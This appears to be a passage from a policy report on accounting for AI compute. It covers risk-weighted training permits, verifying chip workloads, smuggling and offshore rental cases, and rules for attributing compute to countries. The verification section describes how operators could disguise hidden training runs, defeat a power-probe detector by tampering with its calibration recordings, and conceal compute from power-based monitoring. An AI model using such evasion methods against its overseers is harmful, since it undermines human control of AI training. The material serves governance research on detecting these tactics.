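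Exempting named uses would spare large, mostly harmless fleets of chips, as the US rule on rented compute does for recommender systems. But everyone would then have a reason to claim the exempt label. An exemption for drug research would have covered MegaSyn, the drug discovery tool that found chemical weapons agents once researchers reversed its objective. Exempting a whole data centre is riskier still. Suppose the Norwegian cluster were exempt, and were used to recommend videos by day and train a model for eight hours each night. At 40% of peak speed, it would perform about 8 × 10^25 training operations in a year, which is close to the American threshold of 10^26.

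### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

Weighting treats risk as a matter of degree, so that no use is entirely in or out of the account. The tradable permits that Christoph proposes work this way. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability, and caps the total compute for those runs over a given period. Developers obtain permits, counted in units of compute. Independent evaluators then assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings inform a multiplier:

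permits needed = operations in the run × risk multiplier

Developers with strong safeguards need fewer permits for each operation and can sell any left over. The regulator audits runs at random and imposes escalating penalties, so that cheating costs more than complying.

Suppose two developers each plan a run of 10^26 FLOP. Evaluators give the first a multiplier of 0.5 and the second a multiplier of 2 (both numbers are invented). The first developer needs permits for 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the second for 2 × 10^26, four times as many for the same amount of computing. If a permit for 10^25 FLOP cost $10 million, the first would pay $50 million and the second $200 million. The second developer could save up to $150 million by improving its safeguards, which is the incentive Christoph wants to create.

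A developer could save the same amount by finding a more lenient evaluator. Suppose a Norwegian evaluator doubts that the developer's filter against hacking requests will hold up and sets the multiplier at 2, while a French evaluator trusts the filter and sets it at 0.5. The developer would need four times as many permits under the Norwegian assessment, even though the chips, data and planned model are the same. A cap of 10^27 would allow 20 such runs under the French assessment and five under the Norwegian one. Christoph suggests that groups of countries recognise each other's audits so that developers don't have to repeat them. Unless those countries also shared a method for setting multipliers, a low multiplier from the most lenient country would then be valid in all of them.

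Timing is also a problem, because the developer needs its permits before the run, when there is no finished model to test. Evaluators would have to judge the developer's security, plans and earlier models, and perhaps correct the multiplier after the run. The weighted total would also no longer measure compute. With these two multipliers, a cap of 10^27 could allow anything from 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 actual operations, so a national account would need to record the unweighted figure too.

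Christoph writes that "compute is not harm" and says the analogy with carbon shouldn't be taken too far. He sees permits as one of several safeguards, alongside model evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular applications. He also expects that high-stakes runs will be hard to define, that some developers will split their work to stay below the threshold, and that governments might use the monitoring to watch private innovation.

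### Why the multiplier is unlike a global warming potential

The multiplier resembles the global warming potentials that convert methane into CO2-equivalent, since both convert unlike things into a common unit. But once governments have settled on a 100-year period, scientists can estimate methane's value from the physics of the gas, and that value is the same for every emitter, regardless of the emitter's intentions.

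A risk multiplier depends on how a developer behaves, how skilled its evaluators are and what people later do with the model. No experiment could show whether a multiplier of 0.5 or 2 was right for a particular run. If the model caused no harm, the evaluator might have been correct or lucky.

Bank regulation is a closer comparison, and Christoph makes it himself. Banks must hold more capital against riskier assets, and their regulators face the same trade-offs between what they can measure, what banks can game and what they can enforce. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) develops a similar measure called Effective Compute-at-Risk. It scales a model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how autonomously the system acts and one for its reach. If the factors multiply, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP that scores 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach counts as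 10^25 FLOP.

The autonomy score is relative to the most autonomous system in the sector so far. A developer's score could therefore fall because a rival released a more autonomous system, even if the developer's own model was as dangerous as before. Methane's weight in carbon accounting wouldn't drop if chemists discovered a stronger greenhouse gas. The paper compares its measure with the risk weights in the Basel rules for banks, which are also estimates and have still been useful. This is a fair defence of rough weights, but bank supervisors can check theirs against decades of loan losses, and no such record exists for advanced AI.

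### Checking what the chips are doing

Any account that depends on what compute is used for needs some way to check that use. Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to confirm both that the declared work happened as described and that no undeclared work took place.

Inspectors can check declared work by re-running part of it. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used. Inspectors pick a few segments of the run, repeat them on other chips and check whether they get the same result. This can show which model the run produced and how much compute the run used, and the inspectors can then test the model.

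They can also add up the chip-hours that the declared work explains. If they could account for 90% of the Norwegian cluster's time over a year, the remaining 10% would be enough for about 2.5 × 10^25 operations at 40% of peak speed. That would rule out a hidden run of 10^26 operations on those chips, but not one above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The main obstacle is finding a data centre for the re-running that both sides trust to be secure, since the developer won't hand over its model otherwise. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Ansari classes the method as still requiring research and development, which means it has no working prototype, so there are no field error rates to report.

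Researchers have made more progress classifying work from measurements of the chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. They trained a classifier to separate training from other work on nine types of chip. Because an operator could fake the built-in readings, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single H200 chip.

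*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses the same kind of probe but reverses the approach by training a detector only on the declared work, so that it raises an alarm at anything else. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measures power at the edge of the data centre, where training makes the power draw rise and fall about once per second as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results.

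| Study | Measurement | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on the chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% of training detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current into one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second windows of training flagged | At least 99.9%, though without the disguise that was hardest in the two studies above |
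| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a simulated data centre | At least 96% of training runs detected | As few as 27% of five-minute periods, but at least 87% of runs over a day |

The four strategies that Gargiulo and Kulp tried for disguising training slowed it by between 28% and 69%. At those speeds, the 145-day run in Norway would take between about 200 and 470 days. The strategy that was hardest to detect hides short updates to a small part of a model among long stretches of inference. It is probably better suited to adapting an existing model than to building a large new one, so these detectors may be weakest at catching a change of purpose.

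False alarms matter more as the number of chips grows. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time, which would mean about 300 false alarms each time an inspector checked all 10,000 Norwegian chips. Kimpson's detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip, which was idle for most of that time. The same rate on 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of following up each alarm.

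Kimpson also found a way to defeat his detector without triggering an alarm. An operator who slipped 90 seconds of training into the half hour of recordings used to set the alarm level could completely hide one type of disguised run, so inspectors would have to supervise the recordings. Even when the detector works, an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be a harmless scientific calculation.

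Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognising its type. The energy needed for an operation varies with the format of the numbers and the speed of the chip, so an operator can use less energy on the declared work and put the rest towards something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much work could be hidden this way on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity in the declared format. They also built a schedule that hid 41% in practice. With the tightest restrictions they considered, including re-running the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

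If those shares applied to the Norwegian cluster, which can perform at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 145 days, the 41% schedule would hide about 10^26 operations. The 5.9% limit would still allow about 1.5 × 10^25.

New hardware might classify compute use better. A meter built into each chip could count its operations, and a secure enclave, an isolated area inside the chip, could prove which program ran without revealing the model. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip metering would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Some chips already have enclaves, but Ansari reports that current versions don't cover jobs that run on many chips at once, such as large training runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* found no consensus among experts on whether hardware methods could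 work between rival states. Their views ranged from expecting production at scale within two years to thinking it impossible.

These methods identify features of the computation, such as whether it is training, whether it matches the declaration or which program produced it, but not its purpose. A chatbot uses the same chips, the same model and much the same number of operations to explain the offside rule as to explain how to break into a hospital's network. For training, inspectors could at least test the finished model. A multiplier would then depend on that test and on someone's judgement of the developer. The chip measurements would confirm only that inspectors had tested the right model.

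### From dual use to control

Dual use seems to favour the control rule, which would attribute the Norwegian chips to France. Norway can see the building and its power use, and the American cloud company can see how hard the chips are working, but the French developer decides whether the next job is a chatbot or a hacking tool. The developer is therefore the obvious party to ask if the account needs to record purpose. A regulator in Paris could also order the developer to end one job and leave the others running, whereas cutting off the power in Norway would stop them all.

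The developer also has the best reason to lie. In the permit example, an honest description of a risky project could cost it $150 million. Someone else therefore has to check the description, and most of the checks take place where the chips are, such as Kimpson's probe, which would clamp onto a cable in Norway.

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between a tenant that hides training on rented machines and an operator that hides training on its own. The tenant doesn't control the machines' underlying software, so the cloud company can monitor the tenant. The operator could falsify the readings, so an outside regulator would need tamper-proof hardware to catch it. The American company could therefore check the French developer's declaration, but if it were training a model of its own, there would be no separate cloud company to check it.

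Dual use is a good reason to require declarations from whoever directs the work, but a weaker reason to enter the compute in the national account of that party's country. Employers report wages to the tax office, but the wages still count as the employee's income. Similarly, Norway could use a French developer's declaration to classify chips in its own account.

A model's purpose can also change after training, when the developer may no longer control it. Watson notes in *Beyond Compute* that fine-tuning can adapt a model to new tasks with very little extra compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, says an AI system's risks increasingly come from the software around the model and the compute used to run it. Suppose the French developer trains a chatbot with 10^26 FLOP, receives a multiplier of 0.5 and publishes the model for anyone to download. A group in Brazil then spends 10^24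 FLOP turning it into a hacking tool. Brazil's entry would be a hundredth the size of the French one and below most thresholds. Raising the multiplier on the original run to 2 would quadruple France's weighted total because of something that happened in Brazil.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes that a coordinator revise a model's score whenever the model's reach changes. That could work while the developer keeps the model on servers it controls, because the developer can see new uses and refuse them. Once anyone can download the model, the developer and the coordinator might not know who is running it. The argument that dual use justifies control is therefore much stronger for models that stay with their developers than for downloadable ones.

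## Keeping the account current when compute moves

Once the French developer publishes its model, a copy can reach Brazil in an afternoon, and the chips that trained it could be rented to another customer by the end of the month. Carbon accountants rarely deal with such fast changes. They publish once a year, about a period that ended more than a year earlier, and the delay does little harm because power stations and steelworks stay in the same place for decades. A compute account on the same timetable would be adequate for some purposes and useless for others, depending on what had moved.

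### The climate timetable

The UN climate convention requires the industrialised countries listed in its Annex I to submit their inventories by 15 April each year. The data may lag the submission year by up to two years, so the inventories due in April 2026 ran to the end of 2024. UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026) lists 42 submissions by early August, four of them late, and none from the United States. Norway submitted its data tables on 13 April, so carbon dioxide emitted there on 1 January 2024 took more than 27 months to appear in the official total. Under the Paris Agreement, countries also report every two years. UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* gives 31 December 2026 as the next deadline, although the least developed countries and small island states may choose what to submit.

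Even old figures aren't final. In 2026, 41 of the 42 submissions revised the estimate for 1990, usually by less than 1%. The United Kingdom lowered its figure by 2.3%.

A government can tolerate all this because emissions change slowly. The combined total of the reporting countries fell by 0.5% between 2023 and 2024, and Norway's by about 4%. AI hardware changes much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, or doubled roughly every nine months. An inventory of the chips sold at the end of 2024 would have come out in April 2026, when, at that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would have more than tripled.

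Carbon accounts do have one fast-moving source, international ships and aircraft, but inventories list those emissions separately from the national totals. A compute account could hardly treat rented chips the same way, because it would leave out most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

### Carbon leakage and its counterpart

Emitting activities can also move abroad, usually when a country tightens its climate policy. Economists express this carbon leakage as a rate:

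leakage rate = increase in emissions abroad ÷ reduction in emissions at home

Suppose the construction firm switched from the German scrap furnace to the Indian mill because of a German carbon price. The leakage rate would be 2.34 ÷ 0.69, or about 340%. The rate for a whole economy would be far lower, since much of what a carbon price affects, such as heating and driving, can't move abroad.

Carbon leakage works mainly through trade and investment. Steel buyers can switch to an existing foreign mill within a few months, but if a steel company decides to build its next mill abroad, the emissions take years to shift. Existing mills stay where they are in both cases.

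After the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, demand fell there and rose in neighbouring countries, according to the National Law Review (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to be regularly among the ten largest importers of such chips. Chinese companies could no longer buy the chips but apparently could still rent time on them abroad. As with the German builder and the Indian mill, the customer stayed at home while production grew abroad. A location account would record growth in Southeast Asia, while an account based on control or benefit would assign much of it to China.

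### Chips, tenants, workloads and weights

People who say compute is mobile may mean any of four things, which move at different speeds and change different entries in the account.

| What moves | How fast | Entries that change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Weeks or months, including installation | Location |
| Tenants | On the day a contract starts or ends | Control, and usually benefit |
| Workloads | Minutes to hours | Operations by location, but not capacity |
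| Model weights | Minutes to hours | None, until someone runs the copy |

Chips are the slowest to move. Epoch AI says it can take weeks or months after delivery before a cluster is installed and running. Shipping can be quick, even for large quantities. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. If the mix of chips matched Epoch AI's estimate for the whole case, that would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the Norwegian cluster.

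A tenant can change overnight because no hardware has to move. Cloud companies rent out some chips by the hour, though customers for large clusters usually commit for longer. Reuters obtained internal records from Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips. According to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, the records contain 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, or about one a week. These include equipment orders and loans as well as rentals, so there were fewer new tenants than approvals. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) adds that some of the computing agreements run through 2028.

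Workloads move between data centres faster still. Google said in 2021 that it had begun shifting flexible jobs, such as video processing, between sites to follow the hourly supply of carbon-free electricity. Moving a training run takes more preparation, but the copying can be quick. The saved state of a model in training is roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 8 terabytes for a model with half a trillion parameters. A connection of 100 gigabits per second could carry that to another data centre in about 11 minutes. The other data centre would also need the training data and enough idle chips, which in practice is the harder condition to meet.

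If the Norwegian operator sent eight hours of work a day to identical chips in Sweden, a third of the operations would be counted in Sweden, while Norway's capacity would stay at 10,000. A climate accountant might welcome the move if Sweden had cleaner power that day, but for a compute account it only makes the operations harder to track.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the easiest to move. At two bytes per parameter, the same model takes 1 terabyte, which the fast connection could transfer in 80 seconds and an ordinary one-gigabit line in a little over two hours. Copying also leaves the original in place, so a model can be in many countries at once, whereas a tonne of steel exported from India to Germany is no longer in India. The account of the training run stays correct, but it becomes a poor guide to where people can use the model.

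### Renting abroad

The clearest published case of offshore rental is INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* cites a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that INF Tech had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 32 server racks in Indonesia. PC Gamer reports that Aivres, a Californian server maker, sold the racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for around $100 million. Based on the chip ratings in the National Law Review, the racks provide about 5,200 H100-equivalents, roughly half as many as the Norwegian cluster.

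Tom's Hardware places the chips with an operator in Jakarta, and PC Gamer describes a sale to an Indonesian company, though it also writes that the chips "made their way to China". If the chips are in Indonesia and INF Tech uses them remotely, they count as Indonesian by location and Chinese by control. If they had gone to China, they would count as Chinese by both rules, and the export would probably have been illegal.

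Alibaba's arrangements were much larger. Reuters reported that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company, had prepaid Megaspeed and other suppliers about $4.2 billion for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. The Megaspeed records include a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems and a refundable $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems. Both amended an existing agreement under which customers would use chips in overseas data centres without buying them. According to AsiaOne, the records don't identify the end users, show whether Chinese firms logged in remotely, or show any hardware reaching China. An accountant applying the control rule could see that an Alibaba company had ordered the capacity, but would have to find out separately who directed the work.

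Most observers considered this kind of rental lawful at the time. The National Law Review explains that a US rule from October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not state whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. When the US export control agency announced new restrictions in November 2026, it said that the 2023 rule had covered such rentals all along. Companies may well dispute that reading. Until the question is settled, a compute account would do better to record where the chips were and who rented them on each date, and to put the legal label in a separate column that officials can change.

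### The Megaspeed investigation

Beyond the allegations about rental, investigators in three countries are examining whether chips that Megaspeed bought for data centres in Southeast Asia went elsewhere. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the US Department of Justice (2026) says that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed on site with Singaporean officers the following month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The departments announce no charges and refer to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

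On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to its Entity List, which restricts what exporters may sell them. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" of diversion, and notes that the rule does not state that a diversion occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex. In early December, The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reported that prosecutors were still collecting information and that such investigations can end without charges.

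Malaysian officials have described the evidence differently. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that the trade ministry is checking whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary re-exported chips and has never cleared the company. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim, however, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The home minister said police had been looking into chip diversion through Malaysia since April 2025, but he declined to say what they had found, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. Singapore is investigating whether someone falsely declared the destination of servers. Its prosecutors have also brought charges in a separate case over 917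 servers, which no court has yet decided.

The most specific evidence is a gap between two counts. Epoch AI cites reporting by Bloomberg that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued servers at the company's sites equivalent to about 86,000. An accountant would recognise this as a stock that doesn't match its flows:

chips expected = chips at the start + imports − exports − chips scrapped

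Fifty thousand chips are unaccounted for. They might be in China, but the gap alone doesn't prove that, because some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia didn't visit. A cautious compute account would list the 86,000 chips under the countries where Nvidia found them and the rest as "location unknown". If the missing chips turned up in a Malaysian warehouse, correcting the entry would be as routine as the British revision for 1990.

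Malaysia would have struggled to fill in the equation itself, because Megaspeed's subsidiary could import chips without a permit and Malaysia only began requiring permits to send them out again in July 2025. Trade statistics offer a rough check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. This mismatch is weaker evidence than an inspection, since countries often value or classify the same shipment differently, and a server doesn't necessarily contain AI chips.

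### How many chips were smuggled

Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, China would have more smuggled compute than legal compute.

The researchers made two estimates of the same quantity. One starts from the supply side, with a list of alleged diversions in indictments and news reports, and has a median of about 530,000. The other starts from the black market in China, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each probably sold, and has a median of about 700,000. It is encouraging that the two estimates roughly agree, although both rely partly on the same investigative journalism.

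Most of the uncertainty comes from undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling has been detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Suppose that 150,000 of the chips in the alleged cases did reach China (an invented figure). The total number smuggled would then be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and fewer than 190,000 at 80%.

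The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up about 250,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents on the supply-side list, and the allegations in both are unproven. Epoch AI allows that none of the missing Megaspeed chips may have gone to China. An account should therefore record Epoch AI's estimate as a range, on a separate line from chips that someone has counted. Epoch AI also keeps smuggled chips separate in its own ownership data, which hides them unless the reader chooses to show them.

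The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China. It leaves out the INF Tech racks and any other capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it does not measure how much compute those companies control in total.

### A tenant leaves on 1 July

Even if all declarations are honest and no chips are smuggled, the result can depend on when chips are counted. Suppose the French developer rents the 10,000 Norwegian chips until 30 June 2027 and a Japanese developer takes them over on 1 July. An accountant could count chips on 31 December, average them over the year, or record each change in a register on the day it happens.

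| Method | Control rule | Location rule |
|---|---|---|
| Count on 31 December | France 0; Japan 10,000 | Norway 10,000 |
| Average over the year | France 4,959; Japan 5,041 | Norway 10,000 |
| Register of events | France 10,000 until 30 June; Japan 10,000 from 1 July | Norway 10,000 all year |

The change of tenant makes no difference under the location rule, but under the control rule the year-end count badly understates France's compute. At 40% of peak speed, the French developer could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP by 25 May, yet France's entry for 2027 would be zero.

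Only the register shows that one tenant had 10,000 chips available for 181 days in a row, which a regulator needs to know to judge whether a large run was possible. The yearly average gives France the same entry as if the developer had rented about 5,000 chips all year, and a cluster of that size wouldn't have reached 10^26 until October. The average is fairer, though, and would be good enough for dividing a common fund.

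More frequent counts could still miss entire runs. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes about two weeks, so a developer could start and finish it between two quarterly counts without anyone intending to hide it.

A register also has to be prompt. On the climate timetable, data for 2027 could arrive as late as April 2029, almost two years after the French run ended. Even if the data were accurate, they would come too late to help stop a run. To be useful for that purpose, the register would need the operator to report a new tenant before the contract began, or within days of its start.

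Reporting every job would be unworkable because workloads can move by the hour. Reporting only large contracts would be more manageable. If Megaspeed's records are typical, even a company with billions of dollars in orders approves only about one contract a week. A minimum contract size would also exempt the thousands of customers who rent a few chips at a time.

### Slow sites and quick contracts

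Supporters of the location rule can fairly object that the problem of mobility is exaggerated, because the sites that matter most for large training runs hardly move. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents, a cluster of a million needs about 1,000 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. It also needs buildings, cooling and fast connections between the chips, which take months or years to put in place. Splitting a run between several sites gives the developer more choice, but only among sites that exist.

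Officials can therefore often learn where a large data centre will be long before it does any computing. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* relays a New York Times report about one in Malaysia that is due to open in 2027 and expected to serve a large Chinese technology company. The building would stay in Malaysia even if that customer dropped out before the opening, just as the 32 racks would stay in Indonesia if INF Tech ended its contract.

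This argument is strong for installed capacity. An annual count by location, updated when a large site opens or expands, would probably be accurate enough for planning inspections. The Megaspeed case suggests that inspectors should count chips as well as buildings, because servers can be moved to another country. The argument doesn't extend to training runs, where a regulator needs to know who is using the capacity this month.

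Control can change just as quickly through a company sale. According to Epoch AI, xAI was the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used before SpaceX acquired it. The acquisition gave all those chips a new ultimate parent without moving any of them. Since both companies are American, the US total would have stayed the same. If the buyer had been Japanese, a control rule based on the ultimate parent would have moved all the chips from the US total to Japan's on the day the deal closed, even though their location and use had not changed.

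Restructuring can have the same effect with less publicity. Citing a New York Times investigation, Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore unit that 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, set up in Singapore. A rule based on the ultimate parent's nationality would have treated such a unit as Chinese. If the parent then sold it to a Singaporean owner, the unit would become Singaporean under the rule, even if its customers stayed the same. In November 2026, the US agency told exporters to check who owns or controls a data centre's customers so that companies couldn't avoid its rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

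Fast movement of compute is therefore a problem for both rules. A location account stays stable because it ignores changes of tenant, but those are the changes a regulator of training most needs to follow. A control account records them, but it can also change when a company is sold, even if the computing continues as before.

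## Choosing between location, benefit and control

The Norwegian cluster has only one tenant, which hides some of the differences between the rules. Suppose instead that a company from country O owns and operates a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in country H. A developer from country D rents 70,000 of the chips for a training run. A company from country E rents the other 30,000 to run inference for a translation service. After the developer releases its model, 50% of the model's users are in D, 20% are in country U and 30% are elsewhere. The translation service has users only in country J.

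| Rule | H | O | D | E | U | J | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Ownership | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Control of the work | 0 | 0 | 70,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Benefit | 0 | 0 | 35,000 | 0 | 14,000 | 30,000 | 21,000 | 100,000 |

Ownership has its own row because Epoch AI counts chips by owner and because some people would call ownership a form of control. Each of the four rows adds up to 100,000, so a correct total doesn't show which rule is right.

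The choice of rule greatly changes the countries' totals. H gets every chip under one rule and none under the other three. D's total under the benefit rule is half its total under the control rule. J has no chips, owner or tenant, yet the benefit rule assigns it 30,000 chips.

### How the US share depends on the rule

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, a University of Oxford study by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, offers the cleanest real comparison because it applies several rules to the same data centres. It identifies the country where the data centres are located, the home country of their owners and the home country of the chip suppliers. The study covers nine cloud providers with about 70% of the market.

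According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the study found 132 cloud regions with AI chips, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the EU. American companies operate 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. The US share is 20% by location and 66% by provider, while Europe's falls from 20% to 5%. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* puts the US share above 95% by chip supplier, but this is a chart publisher's loosely worded summary of the study.

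Cloud regions vary enormously in size, and the US share by location is much higher in sources that measure computing power instead of counting regions. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same data, reports that China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips are slower on average. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but this count is also a poor measure of AI compute because most data centres were not built for AI.

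Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The share owned by all American companies must be higher, since the other owners include CoreWeave and SpaceX. The 71% is close to the 72% for location, but the two figures cover different sets of chips. For example, a chip in Norway owned by one of the five companies counts towards the ownership figure but not the location figure.

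Few sources estimate who directs the work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American developers and gives these central estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Compute in use | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
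| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together, the five developers directed about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total at about 16 million in operation at that time, so their share was roughly 38%. The United States' share was at least that large, because the figure leaves out Google's search and advertising systems and every other American company that rents or owns AI chips. Counting by use instead of ownership matters most for individual companies. Anthropic has almost nothing in the ownership data and more than a million H100-equivalents in the data on use.

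No source seems to estimate the US share by benefit, but user numbers give a rough upper limit for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's users at around one billion, and the United States has about 340 million people, so Americans could be at most about a third of its users.

| Rule | US share | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 20% | AI cloud regions of nine providers |
| Location | 54% | Capacity of large cloud data centres (Synergy Research Group) |
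| Location | 72% | Computing power of AI chips supplied since 2022 |
| Ownership | 66% | The same AI cloud regions, by provider |
| Ownership | At least 71% | Computing power of AI chips, end of 2025 |
| Control of the work | At least about 38% | Computing power in use by five developers, end of 2025 |
| Benefit | Unknown | – |

Only the 20% and 66% figures are directly comparable, so subtracting 38% from 72% does not show that foreigners direct a third of the world's compute from abroad.

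### Why American jurisdiction reaches 76%

Richardson and colleagues combine two of these rules. They ask how much of the world's compute the US government could claim jurisdiction over, either because it is on American soil or because an American company operates it. They start with Synergy's 54% and add the American-operated part of the other 46%. By value, US companies operate 48% of the 775 foreign projects, so:

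US reach = 54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%

For data centres meant for AI, the American share of foreign value is 56% and the total comes to 80%.

These figures measure possible claims and don't belong in an attribution table. The host countries still have jurisdiction over the whole 46%, so the claims of all countries add up to at least 122%. The overlap doesn't matter when the figures are used to find where the United States could claim legal authority, but an attribution table that used them would count some chips twice.

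The 76% is also uncertain. The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool, checked the results by hand, and found $360 billion of existing and planned investment in 123 countries. The calculation therefore applies a share of investment, some of it not yet spent, to a measure of existing capacity. If American companies also operated the 36% of the value that has no known operator, the figure would rise to 93%. It could also be too high, because the dataset probably misses many data centres in China, which American companies would rarely operate. Replacing Synergy's 54% with Epoch AI's 72% would give 85%.

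The paper also says that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value outside the United States. This figure, which is separate from the 53% of projects with no known operator, appears to count Chinese companies as foreign even inside China. Without their domestic data centres, it would be about 49%. Either way, a host country often has a foreign operator on its territory. In 26 countries, all the investment that the researchers could link to an American or Chinese operator was American. Norway is one of five countries where they found both.

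### What a host government can do

The best argument for the location rule is that a host can act without anyone else's cooperation. Lehdonvirta told TIME that if the infrastructure "is on your territory, then you can enforce compliance". The OECD gives a similar reason for mapping compute by place.

Suppose that in the second week of the training run, a test shows that the developer's unfinished model can break into computer networks. At 40% of peak speed, the 70,000 chips need about three weeks for 10^26 FLOP, so little time remains. H can order the operator to suspend the tenant. If the operator refuses, H can cut off the power within hours, although that would also shut down the translation service in J.

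H also has financial leverage. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital on its territory than with one that serves it from abroad. They model a 100-megawatt data centre, which is roughly what the cluster in H would need. With current chips, it would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a month-long power cut would be an expensive punishment. The owner couldn't easily leave, because a new data centre takes around 22 months from approval to operation even in the United Arab Emirates, the fastest of the ten countries they studied.

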